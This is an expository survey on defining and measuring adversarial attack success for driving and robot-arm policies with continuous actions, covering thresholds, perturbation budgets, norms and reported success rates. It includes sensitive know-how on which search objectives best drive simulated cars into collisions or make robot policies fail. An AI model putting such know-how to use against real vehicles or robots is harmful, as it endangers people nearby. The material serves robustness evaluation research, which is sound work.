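# Defining attack success for policies with continuous outputs

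## Attack success for labels and for continuous actions

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the model produce a wrong output. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, which return one label from a fixed list, so an attack succeeds if the label changes. Many of the systems that researchers now attack return continuous values instead. A driving model returns a steering angle, and a robot arm's controller returns a set of numbers that move its joints and gripper. Each of these numbers can shift by a little or a lot, so whoever evaluates the attack has to decide how large a shift counts as success.

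A policy is a model that takes an observation, such as a camera image, and returns an action. Some policies pick from a short list of actions, such as left, right and fire in a video game, while others return values on a continuous scale. The clean action is the one a policy returns on the original input, and the attacked action is the one it returns on the altered input.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the perturbations as small but intentionally worst-case. They are worst-case because an attacker, unlike random noise, searches for the small change that does the most damage to the particular model.

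The attacker's change to the input has to stay small, because replacing the whole camera image would prove nothing about the model. Evaluators therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make to the input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes one common version, in which the attacker may change any number of pixels, each by up to ε. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents an attack on robot policies that turn images and written instructions into movements, with a budget of 4/255, or four steps on the usual 255-step scale of pixel brightness.

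### The criterion for labels

A classifier computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. Write f(x) for the list of scores on input x, and δ for the perturbation. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, give the conventional definition of a successful attack:

argmax f(x + δ) ≠ argmax f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the highest-scoring class from the one on the clean input to any other label, and the perturbation stays within the budget. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, and only that label counts. Both versions have a condition on the output and a condition on the input, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists them separately.

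Carlini and Wagner define the untargeted case slightly differently, comparing the new label with the correct label rather than with the classifier's original label. The two definitions differ when the classifier was already wrong. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right on only 80% of images, the easiest attack needs no perturbation on the other 20%.

Neither version requires the evaluator to choose a numerical threshold for the output. The model divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet and the top two scores tie. Training has already fixed this boundary, and an attack succeeds when it moves the input across it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed.

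The label criterion also distinguishes attacks from noise, because random noise rarely pushes an input across a decision boundary. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, perturbations made for that network had an average size of 0.058 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and caused errors on 100% of the images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise at 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Across all six of their models, noise at 0.1 gave error rates between 0% and 18.3%. The highest rate came from a linear classifier that misclassified 21.2% of its training images even without added noise.

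### Policies that choose from a list

The same criterion applies to policies with discrete actions. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked policies for six Atari games. Such a policy assigns a probability to each available action, and a deterministic policy takes the most probable one. Earlier attacks tried to maximize the distance between the new probabilities and the original ones. Qu and colleagues objected that a larger distance need not change which action the policy selects.

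For example, suppose a policy's clean probabilities for three actions are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. One perturbation changes them to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The absolute changes add up to 0.80, but the policy still takes the first action, which is now more probable. Another perturbation changes the clean probabilities to 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25. These changes add up to only 0.06, but the policy switches to the second action.

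Qu and colleagues replaced the distance with a margin, defined as the highest probability of any other action on the perturbed input minus the probability of the original action. The margin is 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70 in the first case above and 0.38 − 0.37 = 0.01 in the second. They proved in a short theorem that a positive margin guarantees that the selected action has changed. Their search algorithm therefore ended the attack on a frame once the margin turned positive.

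All of this concerns one frame at a time. Open-loop measurement compares actions on fixed inputs, so the actions don't affect later inputs. In closed-loop measurement, each action affects the next observation. Qu and colleagues reported their main results in closed loop, as the reward over whole games. In Breakout, altering a single pixel in about six frames out of 535 cut one policy's average reward from 224 to 13.7.

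Closed-loop scoring avoids the problem of continuous outputs by checking whether the task was completed, which has a yes-or-no answer. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) does this for robot policies, using the share of failed tasks as the attack success rate. *AttackVLA* (2025) uses two success rates, one for attacks that disrupt the task and another for attacks that freeze the robot in place. "Attack success rate" can thus refer to two different events, a changed action or a failed task. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers two recent robot policies, reports both the drop in completed tasks and how far the robot strayed from its path. Positional errors were 19% to 27% even in partially successful attempts. Measuring an attack's effect on the action itself still requires a criterion for the action.

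### Why "the action changed" is an empty test

The label criterion counts an attack as successful when the attacked output differs from the clean one. It does not work for continuous actions, because almost any perturbation changes the action.

In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) make the same point about regression, which means predicting a number instead of a label. They argue that while a classifier's label should stay the same after a small change in the input, a regression model's output should be expected to change somewhat after any change in the input. A model that always gave the same output would be immune to every attack, but it would be useless. Provable defences guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes a classifier's label. Because these guarantees rely on zero change, Nguyen and Raff did not see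 how to extend them to regression.

For a small perturbation, the output of a smooth policy moves by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to pixel i and gᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to that pixel. If every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, an attacker who knows the sensitivities can choose each sign so that all the terms add up, and the output moves by ε·Σ|gᵢ|. With random noise the signs are random, so most of the terms cancel and the output typically moves by ε·√(Σgᵢ²). The attacker's figure can be larger by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of pixel values, which is about 222 for a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. The copied criterion misses this difference because it checks only whether the action moves, and both expressions are above zero as long as the output depends on the image.

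A perturbation can leave the output unchanged if the steering command is already clipped at the end of its scale, if the network is flat in that region, or if the computer rounds the difference away. These exceptions come from details of the particular system, and a success rate should not depend on them. Outside such cases, the criterion copied from labels gives both noise and attacks a score close to 100%, and the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues found with labels disappears.

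*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of five attacks on one driving model for the same road image. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, the model's clean action was −0.0423, and the attacks changed it to 0.0308, 0.2665, 0.3649, 0.4658 and 0.6737. If any change counts as success, as it does for labels, all five attacks succeeded. But the first moved the steering by 0.0731 and the last by 0.716, nearly ten times as far.

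### The threshold and the budget

What replaces the copied criterion is a minimum size. Let the deviation d be the distance between the attacked action and a stated reference, normally the clean action. An untargeted attack succeeds when

d > Δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where Δ is the threshold. (A targeted attack turns the test round: the attacked action must land within some tolerance τ of the action that the attacker chose.) Machiraju and Balasubramanian wrote down a version of this rule for steering angles, with the symbol θ for the minimum deviation. Deng and colleagues call Δ the adversarial threshold and explain it in the same terms as here: driving models predict continuous values, so success needs an acceptable range of error. At their threshold of 0.3, four of the five attacks on the road image succeed. At 0.5 only two would.

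The lack of a decision boundary also limits which attacks can be used. Deng and colleagues left out two well-known methods, one of them Carlini and Wagner's, because they rely on decision boundaries and other features of classifiers. To adapt another method, they replaced the attacker's chosen label with a chosen number, the clean action plus Δ. They therefore used the threshold both to build the attack and to score it. That may be why this attack's deviation on the road image, 0.309, was so close to the threshold.

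Δ and ε are easy to confuse because both are small numbers that limit a change. The budget ε is the most an attacker may change the input, while the threshold Δ is how far the output must move for the evaluator to count the attack as a success. In the driving study, Deng and colleagues let pixel values move by at most 0.3 for one of the five attacks, and they also required a steering deviation of more than 0.3. The match has no meaning, because one figure is in units of brightness and the other in units of steering. Nguyen and Raff reverse the notation used here, with Δ for the change to the input and ε for a threshold on the output.

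Studies differ in which of the two quantities they fix:

- *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) fixes ε and looks for the largest change in the output. It has no threshold, so its formula defines a worst case and not a success. Nguyen and Raff evaluate their defence in this spirit. With a budget of 0.1, the mean squared error of an undefended model of Boston house prices rose from 14.7 to 48.9 under their stronger attack, and they report that rise without sorting the attempts into hits and misses.
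- *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), on models that predict a number from brain signals, does the opposite. It fixes the change in the output at a preset amount and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it.
- Deng and colleagues fix the threshold for all five attacks and count successes, but they do not hold the five to one common limit on the input.

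Machiraju and Balasubramanian used a generative model to add fog to road images. The fog changed the images far more than any usual pixel budget allows, but they reasoned that a human driver would steer the same way in both scenes. They dropped the pixel budget and kept the output threshold, which shows that the two can be set independently. When an evaluation uses both, a larger pixel budget ε gives the attacker more room and a larger output threshold Δ makes success harder, so a success rate means little unless the evaluator states both values.

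### Three choices for the evaluator

To set a threshold on the deviation, the evaluator must choose a reference, a scale and a cut-off. The reference is usually the clean action, but the brain-signal study measures from the true value. With the true value as the reference, any error the model already makes in the attacker's direction counts toward the threshold before the attack begins, much as with the classifier that was wrong on 20% of its images. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) treats the two references as nearly equivalent by assuming that the model's output is close to the true value, which is reasonable for an accurate model but less so for a poor one.

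What a given distance means depends on the output's scale. A deviation of 0.3 is 15% of the range when steering runs from −1 to 1, but about 17 degrees when the output is an angle in radians. A robot arm's action also has several dimensions, perhaps in different units, so the evaluator has to combine them into one distance or judge each separately.

A steering model does not define how large a deviation must be to count as an error, so the cut-off Δ has to be based on the range of possible actions, the errors the model makes when it is not under attack, or what the vehicle does next.

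## Measuring how far an attack moves the action

### The clean action and the correct action

An evaluator can compare the attacked action with the clean action or with the correct one, which in practice is usually what a human driver or demonstrator did in the same situation. The choice can change whether an attack counts as a success. Suppose the road bends left and the human driver steered to −0.40, on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The model's clean action is −0.05, so the car was about to miss the bend. A perturbation then moves the output to −0.38. This is 0.33 from the clean action, so the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.3. But it is only 0.02 from the correct action, so by that reference the attack fails, and the car steers better than it did before. The clean action is 0.35 from the correct one, so it would have counted as a success without any perturbation.

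Researchers who work on classifiers have the same disagreement. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what each one compares the new prediction with. Write h for the classifier, c for the true label, x for the original input and x′ for the perturbed one:

- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x)
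- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

They note that all three definitions extend directly to other loss functions, so for continuous actions an evaluator can replace "≠" with "differs by more than Δ". The attack in the steering example then succeeds under prediction change and fails under the other two, provided the perturbation doesn't change the correct steering angle.

The prediction-change and error-region definitions agree if the model is right on the original inputs and if nearby inputs have the same true answer. Faint pixel noise easily meets the second condition, but thick fog may not, because it lowers the correct speed even when the correct steering angle stays the same. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) includes the second condition in its definition by counting a perturbation only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, puts the original and perturbed inputs in the same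 class.

When the conditions fail, the definitions can give very different figures. Diochnos and colleagues studied simple rules of the form "answer yes if all of these bits are 1", with random bits as input, and asked how many bits an attacker must flip on average. Under prediction change, the average is about half the number of bits in the learned rule. Under the error-region definition, it is at most one more than the number of bits in the learned rule or the true rule, whichever is shorter. If the learned rule has 20 bits and the true rule has 3, the average is about 10 flips under prediction change and at most 4 under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually cannot measure it, because nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs.

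If a continuous clean action is a distance e from the correct action and the attack moves it by d, the error after the attack lies between |d − e| and d + e. With e = 0.02 and d = 0.33, the final error is between 0.31 and 0.35, so at a threshold of 0.3 the result is the same whether the distance is measured from the clean action or the correct one. With the same d and e = 0.35, as in the example, the final error can be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.68.

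Often there is no correct action to compare with. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* first maximizes the error against the truth, then switches to the clean output because the truth is generally unknown in tasks such as colouring a black-and-white photograph. The squared distance from the clean output is at its minimum, zero, at the original input. The gradient there is also zero and gives no direction to move in, so a gradient-based attack has to start from a random point nearby.

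*BadWAM* (2026), an attack on robot policies that predict future images along with their actions, also uses the clean output as its reference, so the attacker needs no expert demonstrations and can work from the commands that the policy sends to the robot. *When Alignment Fails* instead maximizes the squared distance from the correct action. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) says that regression has no formal definition of an adversarial attack. It looks for the largest deviation in the output and then reports the prediction error on the perturbed test set.

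Using the correct action as the reference has a further weakness in control tasks, because more than one action may be correct. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* that a navigation task often has more than one good route to the goal. If the demonstrator passed an obstacle on the left and the policy passes it on the right, the policy's measured error is large even though it has done nothing wrong. The clean action is the better reference for measuring what the attack did to the policy. An evaluator who cares about harm has reason to use the correct action, but then also needs to report the policy's error without an attack.

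### Signed and absolute deviation

A deviation also has a direction. The signed deviation is the attacked action minus the clean action. The absolute deviation drops the sign, so a shift of 0.3 towards the kerb and a shift of 0.3 towards oncoming traffic get the same value. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* uses a signed rule, where an attack succeeds if the output ends up at least a fixed amount above the true value, or below it in the mirrored version. This rule requires only a large enough shift in one direction, whereas an attack aimed at a particular action must also bring the output to that action without overshooting.

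Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, compared signed and absolute measures in a driving simulator. They painted black lines on the simulated road and searched for the positions and angles that would make a driving model leave its lane. Each run produces a whole series of steering angles, which the search has to reduce to one number. They tried three ways:

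- Summed steering adds up the steering angles over the frames in which the lines are in view. Right is positive, so the search maximizes the sum to send the car right and minimizes it to send the car left.
- Absolute steering difference compares each angle with the angle at the same frame in a separate run without the lines, and adds up the sizes of the differences.
- Path deviation is the Euclidean distance between the car's positions in the two runs, taken over the same frames.

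Only summed steering keeps the direction. The other two measures take absolute values or squares, which turn −0.3 and 0.3 into the same number. But in a sum, steering to one side can cancel steering to the other. Suppose a car should drive straight for four frames with its steering at 0, and an attack makes it steer 0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.4. The sum is zero, while the absolute differences add up to 1.6. Drivers change lanes in roughly this way, by steering one way and then back, so the car may be in the wrong lane even though its summed steering is unchanged.

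Boloor and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in their runs. On a straight road, the steering sum under a successful attack rose and then fell sharply as the model steered back toward its course, which it had learned to do from training examples with a displaced starting position. In the left turn, the sums were also close together, and the successful attack had changed the throttle as well as the steering. In both cases, the search could not use the sum to identify which attacks had worked.

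Boloor and colleagues then ran 600 simulations for each measure in each driving scenario, with an optimizer that used the measure to choose the next pattern to try. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended safely and, for the right turn, the percentage with a collision.

| Measure that guided the search | Left turn, safe | Straight road, safe | Right turn, safe | Right turn, collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
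| Summed steering | 18.2 | 99.0 | 72.2 | 9.5 |
| Path deviation | 64.6 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 24.0 |
| Absolute steering difference | 0.2 | 22.7 | 0 | 95.2 |

Searching with the absolute steering difference found the most infractions in all three scenarios, but the attacker could no longer choose which way the car would veer. The experiment tested the measures as guides for a search and counted infractions to decide which attacks had succeeded. A measure that leads an optimizer to many crashes may still be a poor measure of how bad each crash is.

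Two of the three measures also depend on a second run. Once the car has left its normal path, its camera records different images than in the unattacked run, so a steering difference at a late frame reflects both the painted lines and the car's changed position. Path deviation is also affected by timing, since a car that follows the correct route too fast is in a different place at each frame. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* uses a similar measure for robot arms, comparing the position of the arm's end at each moment with and without the attack. These are closed-loop measurements, so isolating an attack's effect on one action requires an open-loop comparison.

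An attack's effect can also be measured by direction alone. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports the angle, in degrees, between the directions of the robot's predicted actions with and without an adversarial patch. It takes this angle at the first frame after the patch appears, before the two runs diverge. The angle does not measure the size of the movement, so an arm that moves twice as far in the right direction scores 0 degrees. One attack in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) has an objective with two weighted terms, one for the angle between the attacked and correct movements and one for the distance between them.

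### Combining the dimensions of an action

A steering angle is a single number, but *AttackVLA* writes a robot arm's action as seven: three changes in position, three changes in rotation, and a gripper value between 0 (open) and 1 (closed). Let uᵢ be the change in dimension i and n the number of dimensions. Evaluators can combine the changes in several ways, of which these are common:

- mean absolute deviation: (|u₁| + … + |uₙ|) / n
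- Euclidean norm: √(u₁² + … + uₙ²)
- maximum norm: the largest of the |uᵢ|

The mean spreads a large change in one dimension over all of them, while the maximum norm depends only on the largest change. The Euclidean norm is between the two in its sensitivity to a single large change. If all seven dimensions change by the same amount u, the mean and the maximum are both u, but the Euclidean norm is √7 times u, or about 2.65u. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm it applies to.

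Take an arm that can move up to 0.05 metres either way along each axis in one step, and rotate up to 0.25 radians either way around each axis. Three attacks change its action as follows:

- "Push" changes the movement along one axis by 0.06 metres and nothing else.
- "Grip" changes the gripper value from 1 to 0.5 and nothing else.
- "Spread" changes each position value by 0.02 metres, each rotation by 0.1 radians and the gripper by 0.2.

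The next table gives their scores in raw units and after dividing each change by the width of that dimension's range (0.1 metres, 0.5 radians or 1). The threshold is 0.3 throughout.

| Scale and norm | Push | Grip | Spread | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, mean absolute | 0.009 | 0.071 | 0.080 | none |
| Raw, Euclidean | 0.060 | 0.500 | 0.267 | Grip |
| Raw, maximum | 0.060 | 0.500 | 0.200 | Grip |
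| Scaled, mean absolute | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.200 | none |
| Scaled, Euclidean | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.529 | all three |
| Scaled, maximum | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.200 | Push, Grip |

The attacks are the same in every row, but the number of successes ranges from zero to three. Their ranking also changes, with "Spread" the strongest attack by the scaled mean and the weakest by the scaled maximum. The change from "Push" looks small in raw units only because a metre is a large unit for one step of an arm. In millimetres the change would be 60, and position would outweigh everything else.

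Scaling removes this dependence on units, but someone still has to choose the scale. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) computes Euclidean distances on each model's own normalized actions, giving every normalized dimension the same weight. If a model returns only physical commands, the paper normalizes them with statistics from the training data. How much a physical change counts then depends on how much that dimension varied in training, and a dimension that barely varied can count heavily. Partly for this reason, the distances are comparable within one model but not across models, and the paper compares them only within a model.

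Wang and colleagues' normalized action discrepancy measures the deviation in each dimension as a share of the largest possible deviation, which is the distance from the correct action to the farther end of the range. It then averages these shares over the dimensions. If the range is −1 to 1 and the correct action is 0, an error of 0.9 scores 90%. If the correct action is 0.8, the farther end is 1.8 away and the same error scores 50%. The score shows how much of the largest possible deviation an attack achieved, but equal scores can stand for movements of different sizes because the denominator varies between half the range's width and all of it. The measure also suits one of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tested with it, which pushes each dimension towards the farther end of its range.

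Even a careful scale treats the gripper as one number among seven, which can misrepresent what it does. Wang and colleagues describe the gripper state as binary. If a controller closes the gripper above 0.5 and opens it below, a change from 0.51 to 0.49 drops the object, while a change from 1 to 0.6 has no effect. An evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring the gripper separately.

Some policies predict in one step an action chunk, which is a sequence of future actions, so there are more numbers to compare. *FlipVLA* (2026), an attack that alters a model's stored parameters rather than its input, takes the mean absolute difference over 8 actions of 7 values each. If the gripper value runs from 0 to 1, a gripper that opens fully at one wrong moment adds 1/56, or less than 0.02, to that mean. In one analysis, *PASA-KV* (2026) sums the differences over a chunk of 32 actions, including the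 later actions that the robot discards before it predicts again. This sum grows with the length of the chunk, but the root-mean-square difference that the paper uses in another analysis does not. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* counts only the actions that the robot executes. *BadWAM* found that its perturbations mainly shifted movement and gripper commands, by amounts that varied across the chunk, so it records the deviation for each dimension and each part of the chunk. Measuring any of these distances does not show how well it predicts a failed task.

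### Angles that wrap around and actions at the limit

Subtraction can overstate the difference between two angles. Robots with headings of 3.1 and −3.1 radians face almost the same way, but the plain difference is 6.2 radians. For headings between −π and π, the evaluator should take the smaller of |a − b| and 2π − |a − b|, which here is about 0.08 radians, or 5 degrees. In three dimensions, different sets of three rotation values can describe the same orientation. Measuring the angle of the single rotation that carries one orientation into the other avoids this ambiguity. Small rotations per step, such as those of a robot arm, stay far from the wraparound point.

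Machiraju and Balasubramanian attack models that predict a steering wheel's angle between −π and π, and they take the plain difference between angles, without wrapping around. This is correct because half a turn to the left and half a turn to the right put the wheel's rim in the same position but send the car in opposite directions. The evaluator therefore has to know what an output controls before deciding whether it wraps around.

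Most action ranges have hard limits. If a network returns 1.4 and the range ends at 1, the controller clips the value and executes 1. An attack that lowers the network's output by 0.3, from 1.4 to 1.1, does not change the executed action. If success means changing how the vehicle or robot moves, the evaluator should measure the deviation after clipping.

The limits also restrict which deviations are possible. From a clean action of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, an attack can add at most 0.1 but can subtract up to 1.9. From a clean action of 0, it can move the output by at most 1 either way, so no attack can meet a threshold of 1.2. If a model writes its actions as text, the deviation can also be undefined. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* clips numbers outside the valid range, but marks a response as invalid if it has too few numbers or has words where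 numbers should be. The evaluator has to report invalid responses separately or decide how to count them.

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that policies whose outputs were often at their limits resisted attack better. They trained policies to drive a simulated two-wheeled robot to a goal, with actions between −1 and 1, and trained an attacker to divert each one to a different goal. They counted how often each policy's actions were exactly −1 or 1 over runs of 1,000 steps. The attacker earned less reward against policies that took these extreme actions more often.

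Clipping could explain part of this, because a push beyond the limit has no effect, but Lee and colleagues report a correlation and do not test that explanation. Their attacker also perturbed the policy's output rather than its input, and they contrast their result with earlier work on perturbed inputs, in which smoother policies were more robust. The finding is therefore weak evidence about attacks on camera images. Lee and colleagues also warn that policies that keep switching between extremes can shorten the life of physical parts.

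### Policies that choose actions at random

Everything so far assumes that a policy returns the same action each time it receives the same input. A stochastic policy computes a probability distribution over actions and draws an action from it, so two draws will differ even when the input is unchanged. Some recent robot policies, including the two models attacked in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, instead start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps.

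Suppose a policy draws its steering from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.2, or about 0.28. At a threshold of 0.3, about 29% of pairs would count as successes with no attack at all. If an attack shifts the mean by 0.2, about 40% of comparisons between a clean and an attacked draw exceed the threshold. A reader who sees only the 40% figure cannot tell that most of it comes from the policy's own randomness.

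One remedy is to use the same random noise for both actions. A draw from a Gaussian equals μ + σz, where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and z a random number. If both draws use the same z and the attack doesn't change σ, the actions differ by exactly the shift in the mean. In the example, every comparison then gives a deviation of 0.2, so the attack success rate at a threshold of 0.3 is 0%. *PASA-KV* compares clean and attacked action chunks using the same noise, instruction and robot state.

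If the evaluator cannot control the noise, they can average repeated samples. In this example, the difference between two averages of 50 draws has a standard deviation of 0.04, so a shift of 0.2 is easy to detect. The evaluator can also report the rate for pairs of clean draws, here 29%, next to the rate under attack. But averages fail when a policy has several good options. If a policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, its average action is straight ahead. An attack that made it drive straight into the obstacle would leave that average unchanged.

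Comparing whole distributions solves this problem. Duan and colleagues argue that an attack aimed at one sampled action may do little to the policy as a whole, because the policy can still choose a neighbouring action. They use the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. For a clean distribution p and an attacked distribution q over actions a, it is

D = −ln ∫ √(p(a) q(a)) da

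If p and q are identical, the integral is 1 and the distance is 0. As the overlap shrinks towards nothing, the distance grows without limit. For two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the integral has an exact solution:

D = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) + ½ ln((σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂))

The first term measures the shift in the mean and the second measures the change in spread. In the running example, both standard deviations are 0.2 and the means differ by 0.2, so D = 0.04 / 0.32 = 0.125. If an attack leaves the mean unchanged but triples the standard deviation to 0.6, the first term is zero and D = ½ ln(0.40 / 0.24), or about 0.26. By this measure, making the steering this much more erratic is a bigger change than moving its average by 0.2, but comparing only the means would not detect the added spread.

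Duan and colleagues tested the distance as an objective for attacks on three simulated navigation tasks, scoring each attack by how much reward the policy lost. In the goal-reaching task, the average reward fell from 26.0 without an attack to 23.0 under a standard attack that compares sampled actions, and to 20.0 under theirs. In the circle-driving task, their attack was only slightly better than the next best, with a reward of 33.4 against 33.8. On one of the tasks they also tried three other distances between distributions, and the Bhattacharyya distance gave the lowest rewards. Like Boloor and colleagues' steering measures, these results show that the distance is a good guide for an attacker, but they don't establish where to set a threshold on it.

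A threshold on the Bhattacharyya distance would be hard to interpret, because the distance depends on the policy's spread. If both standard deviations are 0.05 instead of 0.2, the same shift of 0.2 in the mean gives D = 2 instead of 0.125, even though the wheel turns just as far on average. The 2-Wasserstein distance, one of the alternatives Duan and colleagues tried, avoids this problem. For two Gaussians in one dimension, it equals √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²), which is 0.2 in both cases. It is in the same units as the action, so an evaluator can compare it directly with a threshold in degrees or metres.

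## Setting the threshold as a share of the action range

The simplest way to choose the threshold Δ is to take a fixed share of the action range, the interval of values that an action dimension can take. If the interval runs from a_min to a_max, its full width is W = a_max − a_min, and for a chosen fraction p the evaluator sets

Δ = p · W

On a steering scale from −1 to 1, the full width is 2, so p = 0.15 gives Δ = 0.3. An attack then succeeds if it moves the steering by more than 15% of the distance from full left to full right. The evaluator has to choose only one number, p, but the rule does not specify what counts as the range.

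### What counts as the range

On an action scale from -1 to 1, a threshold of 0.3 is 15% of the full width and 30% of half the width. Half the width equals the largest magnitude an action can have only when the scale is centred on zero, as this one is. On a throttle scale from 0 to 1, the same threshold is 30% of the full width and 60% of half the width, and the largest magnitude equals the full width.

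Some papers measure the shift against half the action range. *SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks robot policies that predict future video along with their actions, and reports how far the attack moved one action value toward a chosen target as a percentage of the half-range. For the FastWAM policy, the average shift on one group of simulated tasks was 87.8% of the half-range, or 43.9% of the full range. An action that moves from one end of the range to the other has shifted by 200% on this measure.

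Another option is to divide the deviation by the distance from the reference action to the farther end of the range, as Wang and colleagues do in their normalized action discrepancy. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of denominator in a defence against adversarial patches. A fixed percentage of this distance gives a threshold that varies between inputs. With a 20% cut-off, an attack must cause a deviation of 0.2 when the reference action is 0, and 0.36 when it is 0.8.

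The range can also mean either the limits of the machine or the values that occur in the data, and the two can differ widely. The Udacity dataset contains road images and steering angles from a self-driving competition. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) gives its maximum steering angle as 25 degrees either way and divides by 25 to get a scale from −1 to 1. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) describes the same division, but its scaled angles run from −2.05 to 1.9. The two papers may describe different recordings from the competition, but if 25 degrees is a mechanical limit, no recording should contain larger angles.

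The table shows what a deviation of 0.3 amounts to under each reading.

| Denominator | Size | 0.3 as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Full nominal width, from −1 to 1 | 2 | 15% |
| Half the nominal width | 1 | 30% |
| Distance from an action of 0.8 to the farther end | 1.8 | 16.7% |
| Full width in the data, from −2.05 to 1.9 | 3.95 | 7.6% |
| Half the width in the data | 1.975 | 15.2% |
| Standard deviation of the data | 0.27 | 111% |

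A threshold of "15% of the range" could therefore be 0.3, 0.15 or 0.59 on the same dataset. The width in the data is also fragile because it depends on only two frames, the most extreme left and right turns. In Chernikova and colleagues' data, the extreme left turn is more than seven standard deviations from the mean. An evaluator can make the data-based width less sensitive to extreme frames by using the interval that holds, say, the middle 98% of the actions.

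A percentage can also be relative to the clean action. Chernikova and colleagues describe an attack that changed a predicted angle from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees as a difference of 47.5%. That two-degree change is only 4% of a nominal 50-degree range. A percentage of the clean action is a poor measure of how far the wheels turned, and for a given change it grows without limit as the clean action approaches zero.

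### One fraction or several

When an action has several dimensions, each one gets its own threshold. The robot arm in the earlier example has ranges of 0.1 metres, 0.5 radians and 1 (for the gripper), so a fraction of 15% gives thresholds of 0.015 metres, 0.075 radians (about 4 degrees) and 0.15.

The evaluator must also specify how many of the seven dimensions have to exceed their thresholds. If one is enough, success becomes easier as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose ordinary noise pushes each dimension over its threshold 5% of the time, independently of the others. At least one of the seven will exceed its threshold in 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, of attempts. If all seven must exceed their thresholds, an attack that only opens the gripper never counts as a success, even if the robot drops what it is holding.

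A separate fraction for each dimension would allow a tight limit on the gripper and a looser one on rotation. But to choose the fractions, the evaluator needs to know what a change in each dimension does, and the range does not contain that information.

### A threshold of 0.3 for steering

Deng and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 on the normalized steering scale in their study of driving models. They do not call it a share of the range, but the scale runs from −1 to 1, so the threshold can be read as 15% of the full width. If they used the conversion that Tian and colleagues describe, it equals 7.5 degrees.

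They trained three models on the Udacity data, with 33,805 frames for training and 5,614 for testing. The models were Epoch, an entry from the competition with about 34 million parameters; DAVE-2, an Nvidia design with about 6 million; and VGG16, an image classifier with about 68 million that they adapted to return a steering angle. The models' root-mean-square errors on the test frames ranged from 0.091 to 0.106.

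They ran five attacks on each model:

- IT-FGSM changes every pixel by small steps in the direction given by the model's gradient. They ran it for five steps.
- Opt searches for a small perturbation for each image separately, in at most 100 steps.
- Opt_uni extends this search to build one perturbation for every image in the dataset.
- AdvGAN trains a second network to produce a perturbation for each image.
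- AdvGAN_uni trains such a network to produce one perturbation for all images.

The next table gives attack success rates at a threshold of 0.3, starting with the attacks that treat each image separately. The attacker had full access to the model in these tests.

| Model | IT-FGSM | Opt | AdvGAN | Opt_uni | AdvGAN_uni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 59.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| DAVE-2 | 31.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
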